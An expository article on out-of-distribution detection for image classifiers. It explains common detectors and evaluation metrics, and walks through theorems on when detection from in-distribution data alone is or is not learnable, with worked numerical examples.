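# Can out-of-distribution detection be learned, which network layer should be inspected, and does more data solve it?

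## The task, the basic detectors and the three disagreements

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that do come from that distribution are in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because an ordinary classifier cannot decline to answer. If a neural network trained to tell cats from dogs is shown a photograph of an airplane, it still outputs one probability for "cat" and one for "dog". The two sum to one, and the higher may be close to 1. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can happen because the airplane may contain some of the visual features that separate cats from dogs, although it looks like neither. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier and flags the airplane, so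 that the system can withhold the label or hand the picture to a person.

Statisticians have looked for outliers for many decades, but out-of-distribution detection in its present form is recent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which also provided the first standard detector.

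### What counts as out-of-distribution

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the task formally. The training data is a sample of labelled inputs from the ID distribution, with classes 1 to K. At test time, a share π of the inputs comes from an OOD distribution and the rest from the ID distribution, and π is unknown. The goal is a function that assigns each ID input its correct class and each OOD input the extra label K + 1. For the cat-dog classifier, K is 2 and the third label means "neither", but no training example has that label. The paper calls a pairing of an ID and an OOD distribution a domain. A domain space is the set of pairings that a detector must handle.

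Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no definition of "out-of-distribution" in the earlier literature, so they supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite. Their definition requires practically all of the OOD distribution's probability to fall in a region where the ID distribution has none. This condition applies to inputs together with their labels. A photograph of a fox with the label "fox" satisfies it because that label never occurs in training. But a detector receives only the photograph, and some foxes look a good deal like dogs. Two distributions can therefore be separate under this definition and still overlap in the inputs the detector receives, which matters in the proofs about learnability.

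The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of change between training and use. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model never trained on, like the airplane. In a covariate shift, the class is familiar but its appearance has changed, as in a cartoon of a cat. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes, each with its own practical use: a vision system needs a semantic detector to flag a bicycle if it has no category for one, and a covariate detector when it operates at night, where the categories are familiar but accuracy is likely to drop.

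Most researchers in the field think a detector should not reject the cartoon cat. Yang and colleagues argue that in most tasks a model should generalize to changed appearances, and that only a new class leaves it without a correct answer to give. They allow exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious system might refuse anything that departs from its training data. Zhang and colleagues likewise count a blurry photo of a dog as ID. Strictly speaking, the blurry photo comes from a different distribution than sharp ones, but most papers use "OOD" more narrowly, to mean "of a class that the model never trained on".

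Researchers also grade OOD inputs by difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from it. For the cat-dog classifier, a fox would be near and the airplane far. The line between the two varies from paper to paper. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), put a dataset in the near group if it showed only semantic shift and in the far group if its style had also obviously changed. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues sort by content: other pictures of objects are near, while digits, textures and scenery are far. For ImageNet, whose thousand categories leave few obviously distant subjects, they sort datasets by how well existing detectors perform on them. The finding that detectors do worse on near-OOD data is therefore partly true by definition on ImageNet.

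### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier network computes its answer in stages. The image enters as an array of pixel values, and each layer transforms the numbers that the previous layer produced. All the layers between the input and the second-to-last stage are intermediate layers. The penultimate layer outputs the last feature vector before the class scores, $e(x)$, which might be a list of 512 numbers. The final layer turns this vector into one raw score, or logit, per class, by a weighted sum plus a constant:

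$$f_c(x) = w_c \cdot e(x) + b_c$$

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

If the cat logit is 4 and the dog logit is 1, the probability of "cat" is $e^4/(e^4+e^1) = 54.6/57.3 = 0.953$. The exponential turns modest differences between logits into lopsided probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel give this as the reason networks so often return high probabilities for nonsense. When they fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

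### Four scores

A detector assigns each input a numerical score and compares it with a threshold. Papers differ on whether a higher score indicates ID or OOD. In the formulas below, a higher score means the input is more likely ID.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is simply the probability of the winning class:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

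They said this number is a poor measure of confidence on its own, as the 91% on noise shows. But they argued that the probabilities on strange inputs, even if high, tend to be lower than those on ordinary inputs, and that this tendency is enough to use a threshold.

Two years later Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, moved from the output back to the features. Their score measures how far an input's penultimate features lie from the nearest class of training data. They compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much the training features vary in each direction. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

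$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by its usual spread. Suppose the training features have variance 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another. An input two units from the mean along the first axis has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, which is unremarkable. Two units along the second axis give 4/0.25 = 16. The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud in feature space. Lee and colleagues motivated this with the theoretical result that a classifier built from Gaussian classes with a shared covariance has exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier can also have features that are not Gaussian, and the paper claims only that the features "might" be Gaussian.

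Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back to the logits and objected to what softmax throws away. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a cat photograph yields logits of 9 and 6 and an airplane yields 4 and 1. Both receive a maximum probability of 0.953, so MSP cannot separate them. The energy keeps the overall size of the logits:

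$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)/T}, \qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x)$$

Here $T$ is a constant called the temperature. With $T=1$ the cat scores 9.05 and the airplane 4.05. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of the same kind, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number, with softmax maxima of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. They also derive the relation between the two scores. At $T=1$,

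$$\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = E(x) + \max_c f_c(x)$$

Training tends to lower the energy of ID inputs and raise their top logit, so adding the two cancels some of the signal.

The nearest-neighbour score, from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, keeps the idea of distance and drops the Gaussian clouds. Sun and colleagues had run a standard normality test on penultimate features, and the features failed it. They scale every penultimate vector to length one, $z = e(x)/\lVert e(x)\rVert$, store the vectors of all training images, and measure the distance from a new input to its $k$-th closest stored vector:

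$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

They set $k$ to 50 for CIFAR-10. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution but, like the Mahalanobis score, assumes that OOD inputs are far from ID inputs in feature space.

All four detectors need a threshold, which can be set using only ID data. The usual choice is the value at which the detector accepts 95% of held-out ID inputs, which fixes the false alarm rate at about 5% for such inputs. How many OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts depends on data that the designer does not have.

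### Measuring a detector by hand

Researchers report two figures above all, and a small invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a detector produces these scores for twenty photographs of cats and dogs and five of other things:

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| 20 ID | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86, 0.85, 0.83, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.64, 0.52 |
| 5 OOD | 0.94, 0.79, 0.68, 0.58, 0.51 |

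The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Here, 20 ID inputs and 5 OOD inputs form 100 pairs. The OOD input at 0.94 scores below 5 of the ID inputs, the one at 0.79 below 16, the one at 0.68 below 18, the one at 0.58 below 19, and the one at 0.51 below all 20. That makes 78 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78.

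FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID inputs, so lower is better. Here, accepting 19 of the 20 ID inputs puts the threshold at 0.64. Three of the five OOD inputs score above it, so FPR95 is 60%.

The same change in scores can affect AUROC and FPR95 by quite different amounts. Raising the ID score of 0.64 to 0.70 changes the order of only one pair, which takes the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.79. But the threshold also rises to 0.70, so the OOD input at 0.68 now falls below it and FPR95 drops from 60% to 40%. With thousands of test images, no single image has this much effect, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs, while the AUROC averages over all ID inputs.

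Papers also differ in which class counts as "positive", which matters when comparing their results. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, the convention used above, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the classes leaves the AUROC unchanged. FPR95 does change, because the threshold must then catch 95% of the OOD inputs and the errors are ID inputs wrongly flagged. In the example, the detector would have to catch all five OOD inputs, including the one at 0.94, and would wrongly flag 15 of the 20 cats and dogs, giving an FPR95 of 75% instead of 60%.

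### Three disagreements

The first disagreement is about whether ID samples alone are enough to learn a detector. Detection is learnable in a space of domains if some algorithm that receives only ID samples approaches the best achievable error in every domain of that space as the number of samples grows. Fang and colleagues argue from impossibility theorems that nobody should expect a universally working detector, though they also identify restricted domain spaces in which detection is learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) takes the more hopeful position that detection is learnable under certain assumptions, including a limit on how abruptly the density of the ID or the OOD distribution may change from point to point.

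Li and colleagues are pessimistic for a different reason, and only about detectors built on a classifier trained solely on ID classes, not about the task itself. They argue that training a network to tell cats from dogs does not reward it for learning what distinguishes airplanes. In their view, feature-based scores measure whether an input has unusual features and logit-based scores measure whether its label is uncertain, and neither property is the same as coming from a different distribution.

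The next dispute is about which layer of the network to inspect. MSP and energy use the output, while the nearest-neighbour score uses the penultimate layer. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, argue that this approach misses useful signals in the intermediate layers, and *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes the same view. Lee and colleagues had earlier computed their Mahalanobis score at several depths and combined the results in a weighted sum. Meza De la Jara and colleagues still consider the last layer the most reliable single one and include it in every combination they test. Li and colleagues, who use oracle tests to estimate how much signal the penultimate features hold, doubt that any score based on those features or on the logits can be dependable.

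Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Some look for a better statistic, computed from ID data alone, to use on a fixed model. Sun and colleagues are the clearest example here, and they emphasize that their method needs no information about unknown inputs. Others change what the model trains on, either through outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on a chosen set of non-ID examples, or through pretraining on broader data. Liu and colleagues do both, offering energy as a score for any existing classifier and as a training objective that uses outlier images. Yang and colleagues regard outlier exposure as effective but warn that its success depends heavily on how the chosen outliers relate to the ones that appear later. Li and colleagues think that neither a better statistic nor outlier exposure fixes the underlying mismatch, although they call pretraining over many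 classes a useful intervention.

A position on one of these disputes affects the others. There is reason to use other data if ID samples cannot determine what lies outside them, and to inspect earlier layers if the last one has lost the difference between an airplane and a cat. The logits are a function of the penultimate features, so they cannot restore a distinction that those features lack. The network computes the penultimate features from the intermediate layers, so those layers must contain at least as much information about the input. Only experiments can show whether a simple score can extract it.

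Inspecting a different layer does not by itself get around an impossibility theorem, because the algorithm still receives only ID samples. Extra data changes that premise, but it also makes the meaning of "out-of-distribution" less clear. A network pretrained on images from across the internet has almost certainly been trained on pictures of airplanes, so an airplane is OOD only relative to the labels the network must choose from, "cat" and "dog".

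## Proofs that no detector works for every kind of OOD data

In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether an algorithm trained only on ID examples can ever be guaranteed to detect OOD inputs. They answered with theorems about error rates, and in 2024 Fang and colleagues extended them to AUROC. Both papers build on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard mathematical account of when a sample is large enough to learn from.

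### Learning with a guarantee

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "yes" for every number at or above an unknown cut-off. An algorithm receives n labelled examples from an unknown distribution and must estimate the cut-off. A sensible estimate is the smallest example labelled "yes". The algorithm then mislabels only numbers between the true cut-off and its estimate. Its error can exceed 5% only if no example falls in a strip just above the true cut-off that holds 5% of the probability. The chance of that is at most 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. So 59 examples are enough to be 95% sure that the error is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

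In the name, "approximately" refers to the 5% error and "probably" to the 95% confidence. In general, a learner chooses from a fixed set of rules, called its hypothesis space. The space is PAC learnable if, for any error margin ε and any failure probability δ, some sample size lets an algorithm return a rule whose error is within ε of the best rule's in the space, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same sample size must work for every distribution. The guarantee can hold even with noisy labels, because the best rule in the space is allowed to make mistakes.

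### The same guarantee without OOD examples

In OOD detection, the algorithm receives only ID examples, but the rule h that it returns must also be able to assign the extra label K + 1. The hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$ might contain every function that one network architecture can compute with different weights.

Such a rule can go wrong in two ways. Its ID error $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ is the share of ID inputs that it mislabels, including those it wrongly flags. Its OOD error $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. If α is the share of OOD inputs at test time, the overall risk is

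$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

A cat-dog detector that mishandles 4% of cats and dogs and accepts 30% of everything else has a risk of 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.066 if one input in ten is OOD. If half the inputs are OOD, the risk of the same detector is 0.17. (The theory also allows some mistakes to cost more than others, but counting errors is enough to follow the argument.)

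Fang and colleagues make learnability exact by requiring an algorithm A, and a sequence ε(n) that shrinks to zero, such that every domain in the domain space satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[R^{\alpha}(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\alpha}(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n) \quad \text{for all } \alpha \in [0,1]$$

Here S is a sample of n ID examples, and the infimum is the lowest risk that rules in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach or approach. The formula uses an average over samples, whereas the PAC definition uses a probability, but the two are equivalent when the loss is bounded. The algorithm must succeed at every α because, without OOD data, the designer can't estimate how common OOD inputs will be.

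### Why the lowest risk must form a straight line

For any fixed rule, risk plotted against α, the share of inputs after training that are OOD, is a straight line from the ID error at α = 0 to the OOD error at α = 1. An algorithm's average risk is also a straight line, because the algorithm trains only on ID inputs and so returns the same rule whether 1% or 90% of those later inputs are OOD.

The lowest achievable risk need not be straight, because the best rule at α = 0.1 may differ from the best rule at α = 0.9. In that case the curve bends, and no sequence of straight lines can converge to it. Learnability therefore requires

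$$\inf_{h} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h} R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

This is the linear condition. The left side can never be smaller than the right, since no rule can beat the best ID error or the best OOD error. Fang and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal exactly when a single rule can get arbitrarily close to both optima.

An experiment suggested the condition to the researchers. They ran the energy detector on artificial data with 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 training examples and plotted its risk against α. When there was a gap between the ID and OOD data, the lowest achievable risk was a straight line that the detector might approach. When the ID and OOD data overlapped, the lowest achievable risk was no longer a straight line, but the detector's risk still was.

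### Two overlapping intervals

A small example shows how an overlap causes the bend. Suppose ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1], OOD inputs are uniform on [0.5, 1.5], and the learner can use any rule. Accepting everything gives an ID error of 0, and rejecting everything gives an OOD error of 0, so the linear condition requires the lowest risk to be 0 at every α.

Inputs below 0.5 are certainly ID and inputs above 1 are certainly OOD, so only the range from 0.5 to 1 is ambiguous. It contains half of the ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs. Accepting everything in that range gives a risk of 0.5α, and rejecting everything gives a risk of 0.5(1 − α). The lowest possible risk is the smaller of the two, which at α = 0.5 is 0.25 instead of 0.

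| Treatment of the overlap | Risk at α = 0.2 | Risk at α = 0.5 | Risk at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all of it | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Reject all of it | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Accept half of it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best possible | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The best treatment of the stretch switches from accepting to rejecting as α passes 0.5. Splitting the stretch gives a risk of 0.25 for every α, while the best risk approaches 0 as α approaches 0 or 1. No treatment keeps the gap between its risk and the best risk below 0.25 for every α.

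Collecting more ID data does not help, because the learner would still have to guess α even if it knew both intervals exactly. If α were given in advance, this obstacle would disappear, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* points out that detection is then possible for some overlapping domains.

### Every domain, and every domain without overlap

The broadest impossibility theorem concerns the total space, which contains every possible domain. Detection is not learnable there for any hypothesis space in which one rule accepts an input x that another rejects. The proof places the entire ID and OOD distributions on x. The accepting rule then makes no errors on ID data and the rejecting rule makes none on OOD data, but at α = 0.5 every rule is wrong half the time.

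Nobody would expect a detector to separate two identical distributions, so this theorem shows little more than that some assumption is needed. Ordinary classification, by contrast, needs no assumption about the distribution. If the same input were labeled "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time, a sample would show which label was more common, and the learner would do as well as the best available rule. In OOD detection, the sample contains only ID data, so it can't show how often an input is OOD.

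The obvious fix is to consider only domains in which the ID and OOD supports do not overlap, which Fang and colleagues call the separate space. Their theorem for this space is more troubling and depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of rules is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of points for which the rules can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling. Cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1 because they can give a single point either label, but no cut-off can label the lower of two points "yes" and the higher "no".

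For ordinary yes-or-no classification, a finite VC dimension is enough for PAC learning. With a large enough sample, the sample error of all the rules is close to their true error simultaneously, so the algorithm can pick the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample. In OOD detection, a rule's risk combines its ID error and its OOD error, and the sample gives a reliable estimate of the ID error but no estimate of the OOD error.

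The linear condition can fail even when ID and OOD data don't overlap. Suppose every ID input equals 0.4, every OOD input equals 0.8, and a detector accepts only inputs above a cut-off. A cut-off of 0 accepts all ID inputs and a cut-off of 0.9 rejects all OOD inputs, so each error can be 0 on its own. But any cut-off that accepts 0.4 also accepts 0.8, so the lowest risk at α = 0.5 is 0.5, while the linear condition requires it to be 0.

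Replacing cut-offs with a richer set of rules does not solve the problem if the set's VC dimension is finite. Intervals, for example, would easily handle the previous case, but the proof constructs another that they cannot. It takes d + 2 points, where d is the VC dimension, chosen so that some rule accepts them all. The rules cannot produce every labelling of these points, and a counting argument shows that at least one missing labelling uses both "ID" and "OOD". The proof puts the ID distribution on the points this labelling marks "ID" and the OOD distribution on the others. The two supports are disjoint, yet no rule in the set separates them, so either the linear condition or its extension to several OOD distributions fails.

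The theorem also requires that every input be flagged as OOD by at least one rule, and that there be no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. Ordinary networks meet both conditions on an unbounded or continuous range of inputs, and feed-forward networks with the usual activation functions have a finite VC dimension. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* later proved that OOD detection is still not learnable in the separate space when every conceivable rule is allowed.

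### Ranking instead of classifying

Most papers on detectors report AUROC, which does not depend on α. Using AUROC removes the difficulty in the two-interval example. A score that is higher for smaller numbers ranks an ID input above an OOD input with probability 0.875, the best possible value, whatever the OOD share. Detection for that one pair of distributions is therefore learnable under AUROC, even though it is unlearnable under risk.

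The problem returns once the domain space contains a second OOD distribution, uniform on [−0.5, 0.5], on the other side of the ID interval. The best AUROC against it is also 0.875, but achieving it requires ranking larger numbers higher. The earlier score, which ranks smaller numbers higher, gets 0.125. A score that ranks all points in [0, 1] equally and above all points outside gets 0.75 against each OOD distribution, and no score has a higher average across the two. Because both are paired with the same ID distribution, a learner cannot tell which one it will face, however much ID data it has.

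Fang and colleagues turn this into a second linear condition, which requires the best AUROC against a mixture of two OOD distributions to equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each. Here the mixture gives 0.75 and the average is 0.875. They prove that learnability fails in the total space whenever the available scores can rank some pair of inputs in either order. It also fails in the separate space, under mild conditions, if the scores' comparisons have a finite VC dimension and the number of possible inputs is large relative to that dimension. Switching to AUROC therefore removes the problem of not knowing how often OOD inputs occur, but the learner still doesn't know where they lie.

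### Where detection is learnable

The positive results come from making the domain space smaller or the inputs simpler. The simplest case is a separate space, where the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, with a finite number of possible inputs. A learner can memorize the ID inputs it has seen and reject everything else. It never accepts an OOD input, and its ID error shrinks as it sees more ID inputs. Fang and colleagues show that with a single ID class, OOD detection is learnable only if the hypothesis space contains every rule except possibly the one that rejects everything. They infer that detection without assumptions about the distribution requires a high-capacity model. With several classes, a binary detector followed by an ordinary classifier is enough, provided that confusing a cat with a dog is penalized no more than flagging the cat as OOD.

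They extend this to neural networks. For fully connected networks, and for detectors that threshold the maximum softmax probability or the energy, some architecture makes detection learnable in the separate space if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images form a finite set, so the theorem formally covers them. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures. If the ID distribution were uniform over N of these, a memorizing learner would need about 3N examples to see 95% of them. Any practical detector has to generalize to pictures it has not seen, and finiteness alone does not justify doing so.

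A different restriction limits the number of ID distributions. Fang and colleagues motivate it by observing that researchers build detectors for only a handful of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each ID distribution may still come with any number of OOD distributions. If the inputs lie in a bounded region, detection is learnable under this restriction exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each ID distribution, one rule must be nearly optimal both on ID error and on OOD error for every OOD distribution that may accompany it.

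Compatibility is stricter than requiring the linear condition for each pair separately. Suppose ID inputs lie in [0, 1], OOD inputs lie in either [2, 3] or [−2, −1], and the learner can only choose one cut-off and accept everything on one side of it. Accepting inputs below 1.5 perfectly separates ID inputs from the first OOD distribution, and accepting inputs above −0.5 does the same for the second, so each pair meets the linear condition. Compatibility fails because no single cut-off works for both. It holds if the learner can use intervals, because it can then accept inputs from −0.5 to 1.5.

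This result is weaker than it may appear because the learner relies on rules prepared in advance. With finitely many candidates, it only has to use the sample to identify which ID distribution it is facing, and can then look up the matching rule. Preparing these rules requires already knowing which OOD distributions can occur. In the proof for a single ID-OOD pair, the algorithm ignores its training data altogether and returns good rules from a fixed list. "Learnable" here means that such an algorithm exists, though an engineer may have no way of finding it.

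The third positive result, for the "density-based space", does explain how ID data could be informative about OOD data. It assumes a known region of finite volume in which an equal mixture of the ID and OOD distributions has a density between 1/b and b, for some constant b. This means that no part of the region is nearly empty of both kinds of input, and neither kind is heavily concentrated in one spot. Under this assumption, detection is learnable if some rule makes no errors for each domain and the hypothesis space has a finite Natarajan dimension (the counterpart of VC dimension for more than two labels).

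The reason is easiest to follow with one ID class. Suppose the learner picks the rule that accepts the smallest volume among all rules that accept the whole training sample. By ordinary learning theory, its ID error is a small ε. Where only ID inputs occur, their density is at least 2/b, so the ID region that the rule wrongly rejects has a volume of at most εb/2. The rule accepts no more volume than the perfect rule does, so the OOD region it wrongly accepts is no larger than the ID region it wrongly rejects. OOD density is at most 2b, so the OOD error is at most εb². With b = 2 and an ID error of 1%, the rule accepts at most 4% of OOD inputs.

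This argument assumes that OOD inputs fill every region without ID examples, which is why it can treat the absence of ID examples as evidence. Real OOD data may not fill those regions. If foxes are the only OOD inputs a cat-dog classifier receives, most of the space outside cats and dogs is empty, and the lower limit on density fails unless the known region contains little besides cats, dogs and foxes.

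### From the worst case to one deployment

Fang and colleagues conclude that different settings need different algorithms, since no detector works for all of them. For far-OOD data, they show that the nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best achievable risk if a minimum distance separates the ID and OOD supports, the inputs fill a closed and bounded region, and the ID classes are themselves learnable. They suspect that some near-OOD tasks involve real overlap between ID and OOD data, and they leave the feasibility of near-OOD detection as an open question. Where overlap is unavoidable, they suggest training on several ID classes instead of one. If those classes overlap with each other, the best ID error is already above zero, which removes one premise of the impossibility proof. They conjecture, but have not proved, that detection then becomes learnable in some cases.

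They also present the theorems as theoretical support for the softmax and energy scores. This support is thin, because the theorems show only that networks combined with these scores can express suitable rules and that some algorithm could select one. They do not show that a network trained in the usual way to tell cats from dogs will learn such a rule.

High benchmark scores are compatible with all of these negative theorems. The theorems show that every algorithm falls short on some domain, but that domain may look nothing like the one an engineer faces. In the proofs, it often consists of a few isolated points arranged to defeat a particular set of rules. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* similarly notes that an adversary chooses the domain in the theory, while the usual evaluations involve no adversary. It adds that an average-case analysis might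 give more positive results.

A proof that detection is not learnable also does not show how large the remaining error is. If the two intervals in the example shared only 1% of each distribution instead of half, detection would still be unlearnable under risk, but a rule that accepts half of the overlap would never be more than 0.005 from the best possible risk, a difference few engineers would care about. An engineer who sets the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass does not need to know α, because that procedure does not try to minimize the mixed risk.

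The theorems do more to rule out a general guarantee than to discredit any particular detector. Suppose a hospital wants an assurance, based only on the scans used for training, that its system will flag any kind of scan it was not built for. Neither disjoint supports nor a larger training set is enough to justify that assurance. Tests on scans of the wrong body part are evidence only about how the system handles that kind of scan. To extend the assurance to a rare disease that no one included, the hospital needs a further assumption about how scans of that disease differ from the ones it has.

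## Proofs that detection is learnable under added assumptions

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (January 2025), Konstantin Garov and Kamalika Chaudhuri ask what a designer must assume about OOD inputs for a guarantee to be possible. To simplify the task, they use a detector that only separates ID from OOD inputs, without classifying the ID ones, and focus on domains where some rule makes no errors. They prove that if such a rule exists, knowing the share of OOD inputs does not affect whether detection is learnable. As with AUROC, the remaining obstacle is not knowing where the OOD inputs lie.

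### One sample size, or as many samples as it takes

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two versions of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if, for a given error margin and confidence, one sample size works for every domain in the space. It is non-uniformly learnable if one algorithm succeeds in every domain, but the number of samples it needs may vary between domains without an upper limit. Fang and colleagues' definition is uniform because a single sequence ε(n) has to cover all domains.

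Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly over N points on a line, two units apart, and OOD inputs occupy other points of the same grid. A learner with 100 samples observes at most 100 of the N points. If N is 1,000, at least 90% of future ID inputs will fall on points missing from the sample, and the learner cannot distinguish these from points where OOD inputs lie. A sample large enough for N = 1,000 can still be too small for N = 1,000,000. The required sample size grows with N, so no single size works for every N.

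A non-uniform learner also needs a rule for when to stop collecting data. A memorizing detector errs only by rejecting ID inputs, so the learner can test it on fresh ID samples and keep collecting data until the detector rejects few enough of them. An engineer could not say in advance how much data this would take.

### The Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure

Garov and Chaudhuri generalize this cautious detector into what they call the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure. It has three steps:

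1. List every domain in the domain space whose ID support contains all the training samples.
2. For each domain on the list, mark the region where its OOD inputs can occur.
3. Reject every point that has at least one mark, and accept the rest.

The true domain is always on the list, so the detector never accepts an OOD input, however small the sample. As the sample grows, domains drop off the list and the accepted region can only expand. Whether it expands far enough to include nearly all ID inputs depends on the domain space.

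Suppose the designer knows only that the ID and OOD supports are more than a distance τ apart. The procedure accepts any point within τ of a training sample, because no domain on the list can have OOD inputs there. It rejects every other point, because for each one the list includes a domain whose ID inputs occur only at the training samples and whose OOD inputs all occur at that point. The procedure is therefore a nearest-neighbour detector, like that of Sun and colleagues with k = 1 and the threshold at distance τ.

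### Counting the samples

A one-dimensional case shows how many samples this detector needs. Let τ be 1, and let the ID support lie in an interval of length 10, divided into ten cells of length 1. As soon as one training sample falls in a cell, the detector accepts the whole cell. A cell that holds a share p of the ID probability is still empty after n samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected share of ID inputs wrongly rejected. That product never exceeds 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718, whatever p is. Adding up the ten cells gives

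$$\mathbb{E}\left[R^{\text{in}}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i (1-p_i)^n \le \frac{10}{e\,n}$$

At n = 370 the bound is 0.99%. It holds uniformly over all ID distributions on the interval, and the OOD error is always zero. If the ID inputs were spread evenly, 44 samples would be enough. The rest are needed for distributions in which several cells each hold only about one input in 370, so few that a sample can miss those cells.

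The guarantee becomes useless in high dimensions because the number of cells explodes. In d dimensions, the diagonal of a cube is √d times its side, so a cell whose points are all within distance 1 of each other can have sides of at most 1/√d. The same calculation for a box with sides of length 10 gives these numbers:

| Dimensions | Cells | Samples that guarantee an expected ID error below 1% |
|---|---|---|
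| 1 | 10 | 370 |
| 2 | 225 | 8,300 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 215,000 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 512 | about 10¹²⁰⁶ | about 10¹²⁰⁸ |

Garov and Chaudhuri's proof uses up to $(2\sqrt{d}\,R/\tau)^d$ cells, where $R$ bounds the diameter of the ID support. This number also grows at least exponentially with $d$. A better proof could lower these figures but not remove the exponential growth, because a box with sides of length 10 has room for $6^d$ points spaced two units apart, and an ID distribution could be spread evenly over half of them.

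The bound may be much lower for real data, because only the cells that ID inputs occupy count towards it, and photographs may occupy very few. An engineer can check this by measuring what share of held-out ID inputs lies within τ of a training sample.

### Supports that nearly touch

Garov and Chaudhuri also look for guarantees that do not require a fixed gap, since near-OOD inputs may lie arbitrarily close to ID inputs. One assumption is that the ID density is Hölder continuous, meaning that it differs by at most $C|x-y|^{\gamma}$ between any two points x and y, for constants C and γ known to the designer. Such a density cannot jump from a high value to zero. If the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, the ID density is zero wherever OOD inputs occur, so ID inputs must be rare nearby.

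Suppose the ID density rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then falls linearly to 0 at x = 2. OOD inputs lie outside this range but may be arbitrarily close to it. A detector that accepts only inputs between 0.1 and 1.9 rejects all of them and only 1% of ID inputs. The learner can find such a region by dividing the space into small cells and accepting those that contain enough training samples. Detection is also learnable if the OOD density, rather than the ID density, is continuous. Few OOD inputs can then lie close to ID inputs, so the learner can accept every small cell that contains a training sample.

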